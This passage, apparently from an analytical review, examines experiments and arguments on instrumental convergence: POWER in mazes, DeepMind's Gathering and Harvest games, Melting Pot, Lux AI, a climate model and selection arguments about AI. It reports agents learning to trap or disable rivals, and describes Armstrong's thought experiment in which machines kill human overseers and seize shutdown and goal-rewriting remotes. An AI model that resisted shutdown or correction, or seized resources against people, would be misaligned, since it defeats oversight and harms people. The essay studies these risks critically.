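The rival shuts the other agent in even though their goals are unrelated. The conflict comes from the shape of the maze. An agent with a discount factor of 0.1 loses only 0.03 by being shut in, because it gives little weight to anything more than a step away. A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, loses 0.79. For a patient agent, it matters little whether it starts in the centre or in an arm, but it matters a lot that the centre stays open.

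Competition for the best cell matters less in a larger maze. If each agent's POWER depended only on its own cell, the ban on sharing a cell would alone produce a POWER correlation of −1/(n − 1) in a maze of n cells, which is −0.25 with five cells and about −0.03 with 31. The −0.45 that Harris and Suo report must therefore come mostly from blocking and from rewards that depend on both agents' positions.

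### Planning further ahead

Harris and Suo had found that a single short-sighted agent has about equally high POWER at every junction, while a far-sighted one has the most in a few cells near the middle of the maze. When two agents could share a cell, far-sighted agents were less opposed than short-sighted ones, and the correlation weakened from −0.54 to −0.32. One might expect more opposition between far-sighted agents, since they value fewer places.

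The ban on sharing a cell had different effects on the two kinds of agent. Short-sighted agents both had less POWER when they stood next to each other, because each blocked one of the other's moves. This gave them a common interest in keeping apart, and the correlation weakened to −0.45. Far-sighted agents became more opposed, and the correlation went from −0.32 to −0.45. A's POWER was highest, and H's was low, when H was in a dead-end corridor and A was two steps from being able to block the exit.

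Signs of this blocking option appeared fairly abruptly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9, though Harris and Suo report this observation without showing the data. POWER measures the value of having the option, not how often A uses it, and A would have to give up its own freedom and stay at the mouth of the corridor to use it. The way they sample rewards probably also makes the option more attractive, since A's reward depends on where H is. If A's reward depended only on its own cell, trapping H would help only by keeping H out of the way.

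Harris and Suo conclude that banning the agents from sharing a cell reduces opposition between short-sighted agents and increases it between far-sighted ones. This is right for each column of the table, but with the ban in place, the correlation was −0.45 at both horizons. Under the ban, looking further ahead gave A a new way to gain at H's expense without making the agents more opposed overall.

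### What the maze is evidence for

The researchers describe their results as "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis". In one respect they ran the right kind of test, because they gave the agents many different final goals, none of which was to hold a junction or trap a rival. They found that the same positions were useful for many of these goals, which supports the claim Thorstad calls Goal Realization.

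The evidence here is much weaker for Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents will in fact seek such positions. Both agents are idealised planners, so the results are calculations of incentives and don't show what an agent would learn to do by trial and error. They are still informative, and the sudden appearance of the blocking option surprised even the researchers.

The layout also determines which positions are valuable. In a ring of identical cells, no position is central, so the agents would have no best cell to fight over. Nothing in the maze runs out, since occupying a junction doesn't change it. The experiments are therefore relevant to competition for positions, such as territory or a trade route, but provide no evidence on whether rivals degrade their environment.

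Harris and Suo acknowledge that their conclusions rest on "anecdotal examples" and call for a more systematic study. They also note that real rewards are sparser than the uniform ones they used, and that early tests suggested the results depend fairly strongly on how A behaves while H is learning.

### Did the set-up invite a fight?

In *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, the science journalist Morris (2025) includes this work in a broader objection. She argues that such studies may create the conditions under which instrumental convergence turns into zero-sum competition, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In her view, they show that competition can arise in particular settings, not that it is inevitable. Her paper is conceptual and contains no experiment. She traces the bias toward competition to humans' evolution as animals that eat other organisms. That explanation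 is speculative, but her objection doesn't depend on it.

The best reply is that the rewards were not zero-sum. A earned nothing for making H worse off, identical rewards produced complete agreement in the same framework, and the short-sighted agents had a shared interest in avoiding each other. Earlier theory did not guarantee the result either. *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* describes a proof that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always sum to the same total, and a partial result that it is not scarce when all players receive the same payoff. For the cases in between, which include independent goals, it offers only a hypothesis.

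This answers the objection that the researchers built the conflict into the rewards, but three of their design choices could each still make the agents more opposed. They made each agent's reward depend on the other's position, kept H from adapting, and used a maze with corridors that one agent can block. A fairer test would let H learn again after A arrives, reward each agent only for its own position, and compare narrow mazes with open ones.

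### Richer worlds and different objectives

Armstrong's *Toy model*, a thought experiment, suggests that much depends on what the world contains. Its four machines have different goals: to push as many boxes as possible onto a marked square, to prevent this, to push exactly one box there, and to keep two human-like overseers safe. One overseer holds a remote control that switches machines off, and the other holds one that rewrites their goals. A machine can seize a remote by running over its holder. It can also pick up winged sandals to move faster and a crystal ball to predict what others will do.

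Armstrong first considers the machines one at a time and finds the results "only mildly supportive" of convergence, because each machine's behaviour depends on details of its situation. He then puts all four in the world together, with overseers who sometimes press buttons at random. Three of the machines would have an incentive to kill both overseers and take the remotes. Even the fourth would kill one overseer to protect the other, then use the remote to shut down or change its rivals. He infers that richer and more competitive environments lead more agents to behave the same way. This is plausible, but he adds the rivals and the careless overseers at the same time, so the example can't show how much each contributes. He also chose to fill the world with objects useful for almost any goal.

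*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) varies such conditions more systematically. Its gridworlds contain a user and a bystander, each with their own goals, and an assistant that can move boxes into or out of the way. The researchers train the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, which measures how strongly the user's actions influence what happens later. The assistant's objective doesn't include the bystander's empowerment. The researchers then check whether the bystander has less empowerment than it would with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

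The bystander had less control in 27 to 96 per cent of the program-generated layouts, depending on the conditions. Nobody had rewarded the assistant for harming the bystander, so these results suggest that indifference can reduce someone else's control, and they are stronger evidence than a single maze. But even with the same layouts, the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and a more capable assistant did not always do more harm. A cramped world makes conflict possible, and the assistant's objective strongly influences whether it occurs.

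The experiment tests for side effects better than it tests for convergence, because the assistant's objective is already a form of power, held by the user. The user and the bystander also follow fixed policies, so neither can respond strategically to the assistant as a real competitor would.

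## Learning agents that harvest a shared resource

The agents in Harris and Suo's mazes were idealised planners, and nothing in their world could run out. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published two games in which agents learned by trial and error to collect apples. Gathering tests whether rivals take from each other. Picked apples always grow back, so agents can fight over the supply but cannot destroy it. The commons game, often called Harvest, tests whether agents ruin a shared resource, since they can strip a patch so thoroughly that it never recovers.

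### Gathering: a fight over apples that always return

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put two agents on a grid with a cluster of apples. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it picks, and the apple reappears after a fixed delay. Each agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time. A hit earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition. Each agent learned separately with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring.

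The researchers varied how quickly apples reappeared and how long a hit removed the rival. They measured aggression by how often agents fired while both agents were in play. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removals lasted longer.

A calculation with invented numbers suggests why. Suppose that 1.5 apples appear per step, that an agent can pick at most one per step, and that it must stop picking for five steps to aim. Two agents that don't fire at each other get 0.75 apples each per step. An agent that removes its rival for 25 steps gets 1 per step during that time, so it gains 6.25 apples after losing 3.75 while aiming. If the removal lasts only 10 steps, it gains just 2.5, which is less than it lost. If two or more apples appear per step, both agents can already pick one per step, so neither gains from removing the other.

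Leibo and colleagues also matched peaceful and aggressive agents against each other and recorded what each earned. In most of the settings that posed a social dilemma, the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent did better by being aggressive whatever its rival did, but both did better if both were peaceful than if both were aggressive. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent with an aggressive rival never got.

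Aggression also depended on the agents' own properties. Agents that gave future rewards more weight (a higher discount factor) were more aggressive, because the benefit of a hit comes only afterwards. Agents that learned from a larger store of past play were less aggressive, probably because the extra experience helped them dodge more than it helped them aim. Agents with larger networks fired more. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, so it takes a larger network. In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more by catching prey together. Coordination was the harder skill there, and agents with larger networks cooperated more.

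The press overstated the paper's result about network size. Quartz's *Google's AI got "highly aggressive" when competition got stressful* reported that more intelligent networks were quicker to become aggressive. Leibo and colleagues measured how often agents fired, not how soon they started, and their default network had only two layers of 32 units. Quartz also reported 40 million rounds of play, but the figure in the paper is 40 million steps, or about 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps.

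David Z. Morris's Fortune article *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate* (2017) drew on a DeepMind blog post to report that more capable agents attacked more regardless of how many apples there were. Morris inferred that smart robots have no inherent hesitation to harm one another, or presumably people. He left out the paper's finding that even the more patient agents did not learn to attack when apples were very plentiful, because they had nothing to gain. The agents' lack of hesitation is unsurprising, since their reward did not penalize hitting a rival, just as the goal of Omohundro's chess robot does not penalize robbing banks. Both journalists did report the Wolfpack result, which is good evidence against a general link between capacity and aggression.

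Gathering is a clear case of Goal Pursuit, because the agents learned to disable rivals even though nobody rewarded them for it. But all the agents had the same final goal, so the experiment can't show that agents with different goals would converge on this behaviour.

### Harvest: a patch that can die

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017), the supply of apples depends on how many the agents leave. The chance per step that an apple regrows at an empty site is 0.1 if five or more apples remain within two cells, 0.05 if three or four remain, 0.01 if one or two remain, and 0 if none do. Once agents have stripped a patch, it stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps with one hit, but firing earns no reward.

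The rewards of individual agents say little about the state of a commons, so Perolat and colleagues used four measures of the group:

- Efficiency is the total number of apples collected, divided by the number of steps.
- Equality is 1 − Σ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣRᵢ), where N is the number of agents, Rᵢ is agent i's total, and the first sum covers all ordered pairs of agents. It is 1 if all agents collect the same amount, and 1/12 if one agent out of twelve collects everything.
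- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples. A group that harvests evenly throughout scores about 500, and a group that harvests evenly but runs out halfway scores about 250.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step.

The sustainability measure avoids mistaking a rush in the last few steps for ruin, but it does not show how many apples are left.

A group of agents on a large open map went through three phases of learning. In the first, which lasted roughly 900 episodes, they wandered at random at first, then gradually learned to head for dense patches of apples. Apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was near its peak. The agents found no benefit in firing and learned not to do it.

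The stock then collapsed because the agents had become so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when they were acting at random.

After about 1,500 episodes, the agents learned that removing a neighbour when apples were scarce left more for them. They later fired even when apples were more abundant. Peace declined steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels.

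None of these agents was playing to win, so rivalry over a common-pool resource was enough to cause the collapse. On a small map that random play sometimes stripped of apples, a lone agent learned a nearly optimal policy that kept the apples growing. The learning method could therefore produce restraint, so the collapse was not simply a failure of the method. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the map changed along with the number of agents.

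### Fewer harvesters, or an owner

Harvest recovered on the open map because fewer agents were harvesting at any one time. With the beam disabled, sustainability was considerably lower, and agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, attributes the recovery to exclusion rather than voluntary restraint, which fits these results. An agent can harvest as greedily as before and still leave the stock intact if enough of its neighbours are out of play.

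When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents, that agent showed something closer to restraint. It kept to one part of the map, drove the others out and usually maintained a healthy stock of apples there. It also collected more apples than the others did. The other eleven generally stripped the rest of the territory, which was most of the map. In terms of the earlier harvest-or-leave example, the beam raised its owner's expected share of future growth towards 1, so leaving apples became worthwhile.

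These two mechanisms preserve a commons in different ways. Reducing the number of harvesters works even if no agent has a reason to spare an apple, but someone has to keep firing. Ownership gives one agent a reason to spare the apples on its own land, but does not protect the land outside its borders. Both depend on agents taking something from others, either time in play or access to land. Resource acquisition and conservation went together here, so seizing resources does not always lead to ruin.

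Harvests became more unequal when agents could more easily keep others out. Perolat and colleagues found this by giving all twelve agents the beam on four further maps, some of which had walled regions with only one entrance. They also tracked the agent that did best in the first 1,000 episodes. Its advantage eventually faded on a map with four equally productive regions, each with one entrance, but lasted on a map where one region was richer than the others. There was no such advantage on maps with extra entrances or no walls.

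Firing had saved the apples, but the agents fired more than this required, and more than was good for the group. By late in training, an agent did better with a policy of firing than without one, however many others fired, so every agent had a reason to fire. But the total harvest was highest when seven agents did not fire.

### Melting Pot and the value of a locked room

*Melting Pot* is DeepMind's suite of multi-agent games for testing whether trained agents can cope with unfamiliar players. Its second version, *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), includes three maps based on Harvest, called Open, Closed and Partnership. As in Harvest, a stripped patch never recovers, but regrowth is slower than in Harvest.

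The table compares the two rules. "Worth now" is the calculated present value of the next apple at one empty site, for an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, the default in both projects. It assumes that the number of apples nearby stays the same and that the agent picks the new apple as soon as it appears.

| Apples within two cells | Chance per step, 2017 | Worth now, 2017 | Chance per step, Melting Pot | Worth now, Melting Pot |
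|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.33 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.025 | 0.71 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.025 | 0.71 |

Agapiou and colleagues write that a lone agent has no incentive to take the last apple in a patch, except near the end of an episode, but an agent with rivals does because one of them might take it first. This holds if the agent values all future apples equally. With a discount factor of 0.99, even a lone agent may do better to take the last apple if the patch is small. In a large patch, one apple can help many empty sites regrow, so leaving it can still be the better choice. Some of the depletion in these games could therefore come from discounting as well as rivalry.

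The Closed map has rooms full of apples that a single player can defend. Agapiou and colleagues explain that defending a room turns a hard problem for a group into several easier problems for individuals. In one test, two trained agents start in rooms with one entrance while unfamiliar players, who never fire but harvest unsustainably, try to get in. To do well, the trained agents have to keep them out and pace their own harvest. Agapiou and colleagues expect agents to learn this pacing more easily once they can exclude others.

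The players could in principle take turns and collect just as much without the inequality, but Agapiou and colleagues had never seen agents learn to do this on their own. They add that their scoring would not reward it, since the score is the average harvest of the trained agents and does not depend on how they divide it. A high score on these maps is therefore evidence of a good harvest, which the agents may have achieved by guarding a door.

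They also trained agents that shared their rewards, so each learned to increase the group's average reward. Across the suite, these agents did worse than self-interested ones, partly because it is hard for an agent to tell which of its actions helped the group. But they did best on the Open and Partnership maps. Sharing rewards addresses the problem directly, because an agent no longer loses anything when another picks the apple it left.

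### Did newer learners change the result?

Two studies from 2026 repeated the basic experiment, rewarding each agent only for its own apples, and then tried to prevent the collapse. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, by Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, used both the deep Q-network and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a more recent method that adjusts the agent's policy directly. Wu trained ten agents with deep Q-networks. In all of these experiments, agents could remove one another with a beam.

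| Experiment | Learning method | Result when agents earn only from their own apples |
|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues, open map | Deep Q-network | Collapse, then recovery as agents fired more |
| Caftory and colleagues | Deep Q-network, one run | Collapse, then recovery |
| Caftory and colleagues | PPO | Collapse without recovery |
| Wu | Deep Q-network, ten runs | Decline without recovery |

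In Wu's experiment, the average harvest per agent peaked at about 67 apples early in training and then fell to about 50. Sustainability fell from about 480 to 260. Caftory and colleagues found that their PPO agents kept over-harvesting across a range of training settings, even with prolonged training.

Caftory and colleagues suggest that PPO fails because it learns only from recent play, which contains no examples of a healthy stock once every agent is greedy. A deep Q-network also learns from older, stored experience, which may help it to recover. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Wu's agents used deep Q-networks and did not recover. Wu's agents could also see only five cells in each direction, whereas those of Perolat and colleagues could see 20 cells ahead and ten to each side. An agent with a short view may find it harder to hold territory, although neither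 study tested this.

The finding that the resource collapses has therefore held up better than the finding that it recovers. A beam lets agents relieve pressure on the stock, but whether they learn to do so depends on details of the training and the map.

Both 2026 studies prevented the collapse by changing what the agents were rewarded for. Wu added a reward for reputation. An agent's reputation falls if others see it eat one of the last two apples in view, or fire at an agent in good standing. It rises if others see it stand next to one of those apples without eating it. When no apples are in view, everyone nearby loses reputation. With this reward, the average harvest rose to more than 110 apples per agent, and the agents became more peaceful.

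Wu describes the cooperation as something the agents learned without anyone prescribing it. Nobody prescribed their movements, but the assessment rules specify the restraint Wu wanted and reward it. A perfect reputation earns 1 at every step, the same as eating an apple, so over an episode it can be worth far more than all the apples an agent collects. The experiment is good evidence that a large reward for restraint produces restraint, but weaker evidence that reputation would restrain agents rewarded mainly for apples.

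In one version, agents averaged their opinions with those of nearby agents, and in another with those of the whole population. Sharing opinions with everyone gave the largest harvest and the highest sustainability, but less equality than the version without any reputation. Wu suggests that a bad reputation known to everyone exposes an agent to repeated removal and leaves it little chance to recover. Sharing opinions only locally kept most of the benefit and avoided most of the inequality. Agents still excluded others, but now directed more of the exclusion at those with bad reputations.

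Caftory and colleagues ranked whole episodes by a measure such as efficiency, rather than writing rules about apples, and trained a model to predict which behaviour led to higher-ranked episodes. The agents then learned from the model's predictions instead of from the apples they ate. In one version, the model came to give a low reward for eating an isolated apple, although the researchers had not given it the rules for how apples regrow. The agents avoided the collapse in both versions. When the target was efficiency alone, equality fell steadily in one version, and adding equality to the target kept it high. Caftory and colleagues call this a proof of concept because they tested the method in one game, with rankings free of human error.

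Researchers still use Harvest to test new training objectives and methods. Two examples from 2026 are *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, which is about balancing efficiency and fairness, and *Phi-Actor-Critic*, which uses Melting Pot's Open map.

Across these experiments, depletion stopped most reliably when an agent had secure access to its own patch or when its reward included the state of the group. In both cases, an agent that leaves an apple unpicked benefits from the regrowth. Newer algorithms did not make self-interested agents spare apples that their rivals could take.

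The games also leave out most of what Ostrom found in real commons. Perolat and colleagues point out that their agents cannot bargain, build consensus or appeal to an official. Wu's agents are closer to the people in real commons, since they watch one another, share what they have seen and punish offenders. But Wu wrote the norms for them and assumed that everything they shared was honest.

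## Games in which protecting the environment helps a competitor win

In the Harvest experiments, agents spared apples most reliably when they held territory, but none of them was trying to beat another agent. In the Lux AI contest, a side wins only by finishing ahead of its rival, and a stand of trees that either side strips bare never grows back. Agents trained over millions of matches learned to protect the trees until a match was nearly over. A climate simulation offers a weaker second example, in which an agent whose only goal is economic output has a reason to cut carbon emissions.

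### Cities that burn wood

Lux began as a programming contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. *Emergent Collective Intelligence from Massive-Agent Cooperation and Competition* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) trained agents under the rules of the contest's first season. Two sides start in mirrored positions on a square map, each with one worker and one city tile. Workers gather resources, and a worker carrying 100 units can turn them into a new city tile. City tiles can build more workers. The side with more city tiles after 360 turns wins.

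The match has nine nights of ten turns each, and cities burn fuel at night. A lone city tile burns 23 units a turn, and each friendly tile next to it reduces that by 5. If a city runs out of fuel, all its tiles disappear. A lone tile takes 100 units to build and needs 2,070 units of fuel to last all nine nights, so a side that puts everything into building will soon lose what it built.

There are three fuels. A side has to do research before it can mine the better two.

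| Fuel | Research points needed | Fuel gathered per turn from one tile | Regrows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 0 | 20 | Yes, unless cut to zero |
| Coal | 50 | 50 | No |
| Uranium | 200 | 80 | No |

Each turn, a wood tile holding less than 500 units grows by 2.5 per cent of what it holds, rounded up. Even a nearly full tile gains only 13 units a turn, while a worker next to it can take 20, so a worker that never stops cutting will eventually destroy the tile.

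### How the agents came to spare the trees

Chen and colleagues trained a single neural network to control every worker and city tile on a side. It learned by self-play, meaning it played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. The researchers used different rewards in three phases of training, none of which rewarded leaving trees standing. In the first phase, the network earned small rewards for gathering fuel, doing research, and building units and city tiles. In the second, it earned a reward only at the end of a match, equal to the square root of its lead in city tiles, or minus the square root of its deficit. In the last, it received 1 for a win and -1 for a loss.

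Early in training, the agents built more city tiles than they could fuel and lost large cities overnight. Later, they matched city growth to the fuel supply, left trees standing and built cities beside the woods to keep the rival out. Chen and colleagues measured the change by dividing all the wood collected in a match by the wood on the map at the start. This ratio rose during training and at times exceeded 500 per cent.

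Under the game's rules, two sides that felled every tree at once would collect about 100 per cent of the original stock. If they cut only the regrowth for all 360 turns, they would collect nine times the original stock, and felling the remaining trees at the end would bring the total to about 1,000 per cent. The agents at their best collected roughly half of that. Some regrowth would happen without any restraint, because a side with few workers can't cut much at first. The rise in the percentage collected over the course of training is therefore better evidence of learned protection than the percentage from any one match.

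### Did protecting the forest win matches?

The trained network won about 90 per cent of its matches against the program from Toad Brigade, the team that won the Kaggle contest. On the smallest maps, a network trained only on the first phase's rewards won about half of its matches. Adding the second phase raised this to 85 per cent, and adding the third raised it above 90. A network trained on wins and losses from the start learned almost nothing and won almost no matches.

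These figures are for the whole strategy, which also included compact cities, defensive walls and coordinated movement. Chen and colleagues did not compare the network with an otherwise similar one that did not protect trees. They also measured the wood ratio in self-play, where both sides had learned the same habits, so it does not show how much wood the network spared against Toad Brigade.

There is still a fairly good case that protecting the trees helped a side win. The last two training phases rewarded only the match result, so a habit that regularly lost matches would probably not have survived them. Protection would also help under the game's rules, since a side with a lasting supply of wood can keep more cities alive. But this is an inference from the training and the rules, and the number of wins that protection added is unknown.

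### The rival's wood and the last turns

Protection makes less sense for trees that the rival can also reach. When a wood tile can't meet all the workers' requests, the rules divide the wood equally among those still asking for more. If each side has one worker there, each can expect half. By the harvest-or-leave calculation, a player that cares only about its lead should take the wood in that case, whatever the growth rate. It could even gain an advantage by cutting a tile to zero just to deny the rival fuel.

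Chen and colleagues describe the agents capturing resources but do not report whether they protected the environment. The network sent workers to occupy key resources, and workers lined up in diagonal rows to hold ground and block the enemy. Cities served as walls, since no unit can enter an enemy city tile. In one match against a version in which every worker made its own decisions, the network controlled every resource on the map by turn 120.

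Capturing a wood makes a side more likely to benefit from letting it grow. At 2.5 per cent growth per turn, a side that cares only about its lead should leave wood for one turn only if it expects to get nearly 99 per cent of it. Over 28 turns, the wood roughly doubles, so an expected share of just over 75 per cent is enough. A side that can hold a wood for most of a day-and-night cycle therefore has a much stronger reason to spare it than one that expects a raid next turn. Lux is a counterexample to the claim that competitors degrade their environment, but it supports the claim that they acquire resources, because the agents protected the forest largely by taking control of it.

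The agents stopped protecting trees when it was no longer useful, and rapidly felled all the protected ones when a match was about to end. In one match that Chen and colleagues plotted, the stored fuel grew until turn 240, after which the network put more into building city tiles. The final ten turns are a night, so the agents had to keep enough fuel for the new tiles to survive. Sometimes the cities finished with very little fuel left.

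### Two economies under one atmosphere

Workers can surround a wood, but an economy cannot fence off its share of the atmosphere. Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with reinforcement learning explored socio-environmental simulations*, a study first released in 2024, let several learning agents each run an economy under the same sky. The model has three variables:

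- A is the excess carbon in the atmosphere, which all agents share.
- Y is an agent's yearly economic output.
- S is an agent's stock of knowledge about renewable energy.

Output creates demand for energy. Fossil fuels supply part of it and add to atmospheric carbon (A), while renewables supply the rest and add to knowledge of renewable energy (S). More knowledge shifts the balance towards renewables. Carbon slowly leaves the atmosphere, and the carbon that remains slows each economy's growth.

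The simulation starts with 240 billion tonnes of excess carbon. Left alone, it drifts towards a "black" point with 350 billion tonnes, a stagnant economy and no knowledge of renewables. The desirable end is a "green" point with no excess carbon and unlimited growth in output and knowledge. Each simulated year, an agent can halve its underlying growth rate, make renewables cheaper relative to fossil fuels, do both, or do neither. A run fails if carbon exceeds a limit or output falls below a minimum.

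In the competitive experiment, one agent always had a sustainability reward, which grew with its distance from those limits. The other had the same reward, a reward for economic output, or a reward for carbon itself. The researchers' "win rate" is the share of runs in which the whole simulation reached the green point, not the share in which one agent beat the other. Neither agent gained from the other's losses, so the competition here is a conflict of aims, which is a weaker condition than playing to win.

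When all agents had the sustainability reward, they reached the green point in over 90 per cent of runs, given enough training. When one of two agents was rewarded for output instead, the rate fell to 7 per cent. An agent rewarded for carbon overrode its partner's efforts, unsurprisingly, since pollution was its final goal. The output agent is more informative about instrumental convergence because its reward did not include carbon.

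### Why an agent that wants output cuts carbon

Output in the model grows by 3 per cent a year before climate damage, and the damage cancels this growth when A reaches 350 billion tonnes. Net growth is therefore 3 × (1 − A/350) per cent a year. The table applies this formula and two variations of it, one for an agent that halves its underlying growth and one for an agent that suffers only a quarter of the usual damage.

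| Excess carbon, billion tonnes | Normal growth | With underlying growth halved | With a quarter of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 120 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| 240 (start) | 0.9% | −0.6% | 2.5% |
| 345 (limit) | 0.0% | −1.5% | 2.3% |

Halving the starting level of carbon would roughly double an economy's growth, so an agent that cares only about output has a reason to reduce carbon. Making renewables cheaper does this, and the output equation includes no penalty for it. The agent could also reduce emissions by halving its growth, but its economy would start shrinking at once. Rudd-Jones and colleagues found that the output agent consistently chose the energy transition, as these incentives suggest.

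This was rarely enough. An output agent on its own never reached the green point, so the successes in the mixed runs depended on a partner with the sustainability reward. Early in a run, sustainability agents usually combined cheaper renewables with slower growth. The output agent had no immediate reason to slow its growth, and its expanding economy kept raising energy demand. The output agent is a partial counterexample at best, since it chose a cleaner way to grow but did not grow more slowly to protect the climate.

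The training may also explain part of the failure. Each agent learned separately and treated the other as part of its surroundings, without modelling how it would respond. Rudd-Jones and colleagues suggest that methods that take more account of other agents could do better. The 7 per cent therefore measures what these learners did, and a better strategy might exist for the sustainability agent.

Another of their experiments tests the incentive more directly. Both agents had the sustainability reward, but the researchers reduced the climate damage that one of them suffered. As the damage fell, the protected agent earned more and the simulation reached the green point less often. With a quarter of the usual damage, its path looked much like that of an agent rewarded for output. Rudd-Jones and colleagues suggest that it was unaware of how its growth affected the climate. That may be part of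 the explanation, but the agent could still observe the carbon level. Judging by the table, a simpler explanation is that it could do well without much improvement in the climate. At the start, removing all the excess carbon would add about 2 percentage points to a normal agent's growth but only half a point to the protected agent's.

### How much the rules decide

In both simulations, conservation can be an instrumental goal, a means to city tiles in Lux and to growth in the climate model. This holds only while the agent that conserves gets enough of the benefit. A side in Lux could secure that benefit by guarding its woods, and an economy in the climate model grew faster by conserving, even though the other economy benefited too.

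The designers built much of the incentive to protect the environment into the rules. Wood regrows, cities need fuel every night, and a match lasts long enough to make waiting for regrowth worthwhile. If a match lasted 40 turns instead of 360, a stand of trees kept at a constant size would yield only its own volume in regrowth, leaving much less reason to wait. The researchers also gave the network an input marking which wood could regrow, and they had one network control all of a side's workers, which removed any rivalry among them. Hundreds of workers with separate rewards might have overharvested their own side's forest, as the Harvest agents did with their apples. In the climate model, the designers made carbon hurt every economy and let the energy transition happen without reducing output. If the transition had a realistic economic cost, the output agent would have less reason to choose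 it, and Rudd-Jones and colleagues note that the biggest polluters may in reality suffer little of the damage.

Rules that make conservation profitable don't guarantee that agents will learn it. The Lux rules were the same for the network that overbuilt its cities early in training and for the one that later managed its fuel. Designers can come closer to a guarantee by scoring players on how much of a resource they have left, as in the contest's second season. According to *Centralized control for multi-agent RL in a complex Real-Time-Strategy game* (2023), the player with more lichen at the end of that game wins, unless a player has already lost all its factories. Growing lichen is then part of the final goal, so a player has no reason to strip its own lichen on the last turn.

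## Does competition select for hoarders? The selection argument and resource-division tournaments

The agents in the games so far took resources, or spared them, because they had worked out or learned what paid. Competition could also fill a population with heavy takers without any agent working anything out. If agents that take more leave more successors, then most agents will eventually descend from takers, whatever they want the resources for. The argument has four premises:

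1. Agents differ in how much they take.
2. An agent's copies or successors take about as much as it did.
3. Agents that take more grow faster or gain more copies.
4. Nothing stops the process before takers make up most of the population.

In Bostrom's argument, by contrast, an agent acquires resources because it foresees that they will serve its final goal, and it keeps that goal. Selection acts on behaviour, so an agent that takes resources out of habit, or because it wants them for their own sake, spreads as well as one that plans. The selection argument predicts which agents will be left after a long contest, but it is little help in predicting what any particular agent will do today. It also suggests that competition could narrow the range of final goals, which Bostrom's argument does not imply.

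The two arguments can even conflict. If agents with every kind of goal reason that they should grow first and spend later, they all take equally much, and selection has no differences to act on. Selection favours takers only if some agents hold back, for instance because they have scruples or because their goals are urgent. An agent that wants people to be well fed this year, for example, has to spend on food this year.

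### From interstellar colonists to AI companies

The economist Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He argued that if light speed limits travel, selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave, even though nobody knows what advanced civilizations would want. Those colonists would come from lines that used their resources to send out new seeds quickly, since slower lines fall behind. Hanson used this to predict where colonists would settle, how long they would stay and how many seeds they would launch. His model also predicted large quiet regions with vast unused resources, so a race at the frontier need not use up everything behind it.

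The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the selection argument to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, traits that carry over from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. He argued that AI development meets all three conditions. He expected companies and armed forces under competitive pressure to keep the systems that get results, which would favour AIs that gain influence at people's expense. At first, people do the selecting by choosing which models to copy and deploy.

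### Where each premise can fail

The first premise, variation, is weaker if most agents are copies of a few models, although copies with different instructions may still behave differently. It fails if one agent controls everything, because there are no other agents for it to outgrow.

The second premise is also less secure for software than for animals, because a developer can retrain a model to remove a trait from the next version. This helps only if the developer notices the trait and wants to remove it, and a company whose model wins contracts by taking too many resources may not want to.

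The third premise conflates growing by taking resources with gaining copies. Buyers copy a model because it is useful to them, much as farmers breed docile cattle. Users have a reason to drop a model that takes from them but may be pleased with one that takes from third parties, so selection by buyers protects buyers better than it protects anyone else.

Whether taking leads to growth depends on who bears the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that takers harvest two units from a shared stock for every unit that restrained agents harvest, and that each kind leaves successors in proportion to its harvest. Takers that start as 1 per cent of the population become a majority after seven generations. Even if the stock shrinks, the poorer harvest reduces both kinds in the same proportion, so the takers' share rises just as fast.

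If each family line has its own patch instead, a restrained line harvests only the regrowth and stays the same size. A taker line doubles in the first generation, but its patch yields half as much in each generation after that. The line stays at double its original size in the second generation, returns to its original size in the third and falls to a quarter of it in the fourth. Selection therefore favours takers on shared land and restrained lines on private land, the same division that appeared among the Harvest agents.

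Taking more can also leave an agent with less in the long run when it meets the same agents again. *Generosity, selfishness and exploitation as optimal greedy strategies for resource sharing* (2019) models two players who repeatedly divide a resource, each trying only to maximise its own gain. Depending on the conditions, the best strategies are for both to keep the larger part, for one to keep it while the other is generous, or for both to share. Generosity is optimal when the players give the future enough weight, because an equal split can give its proposer more over time.

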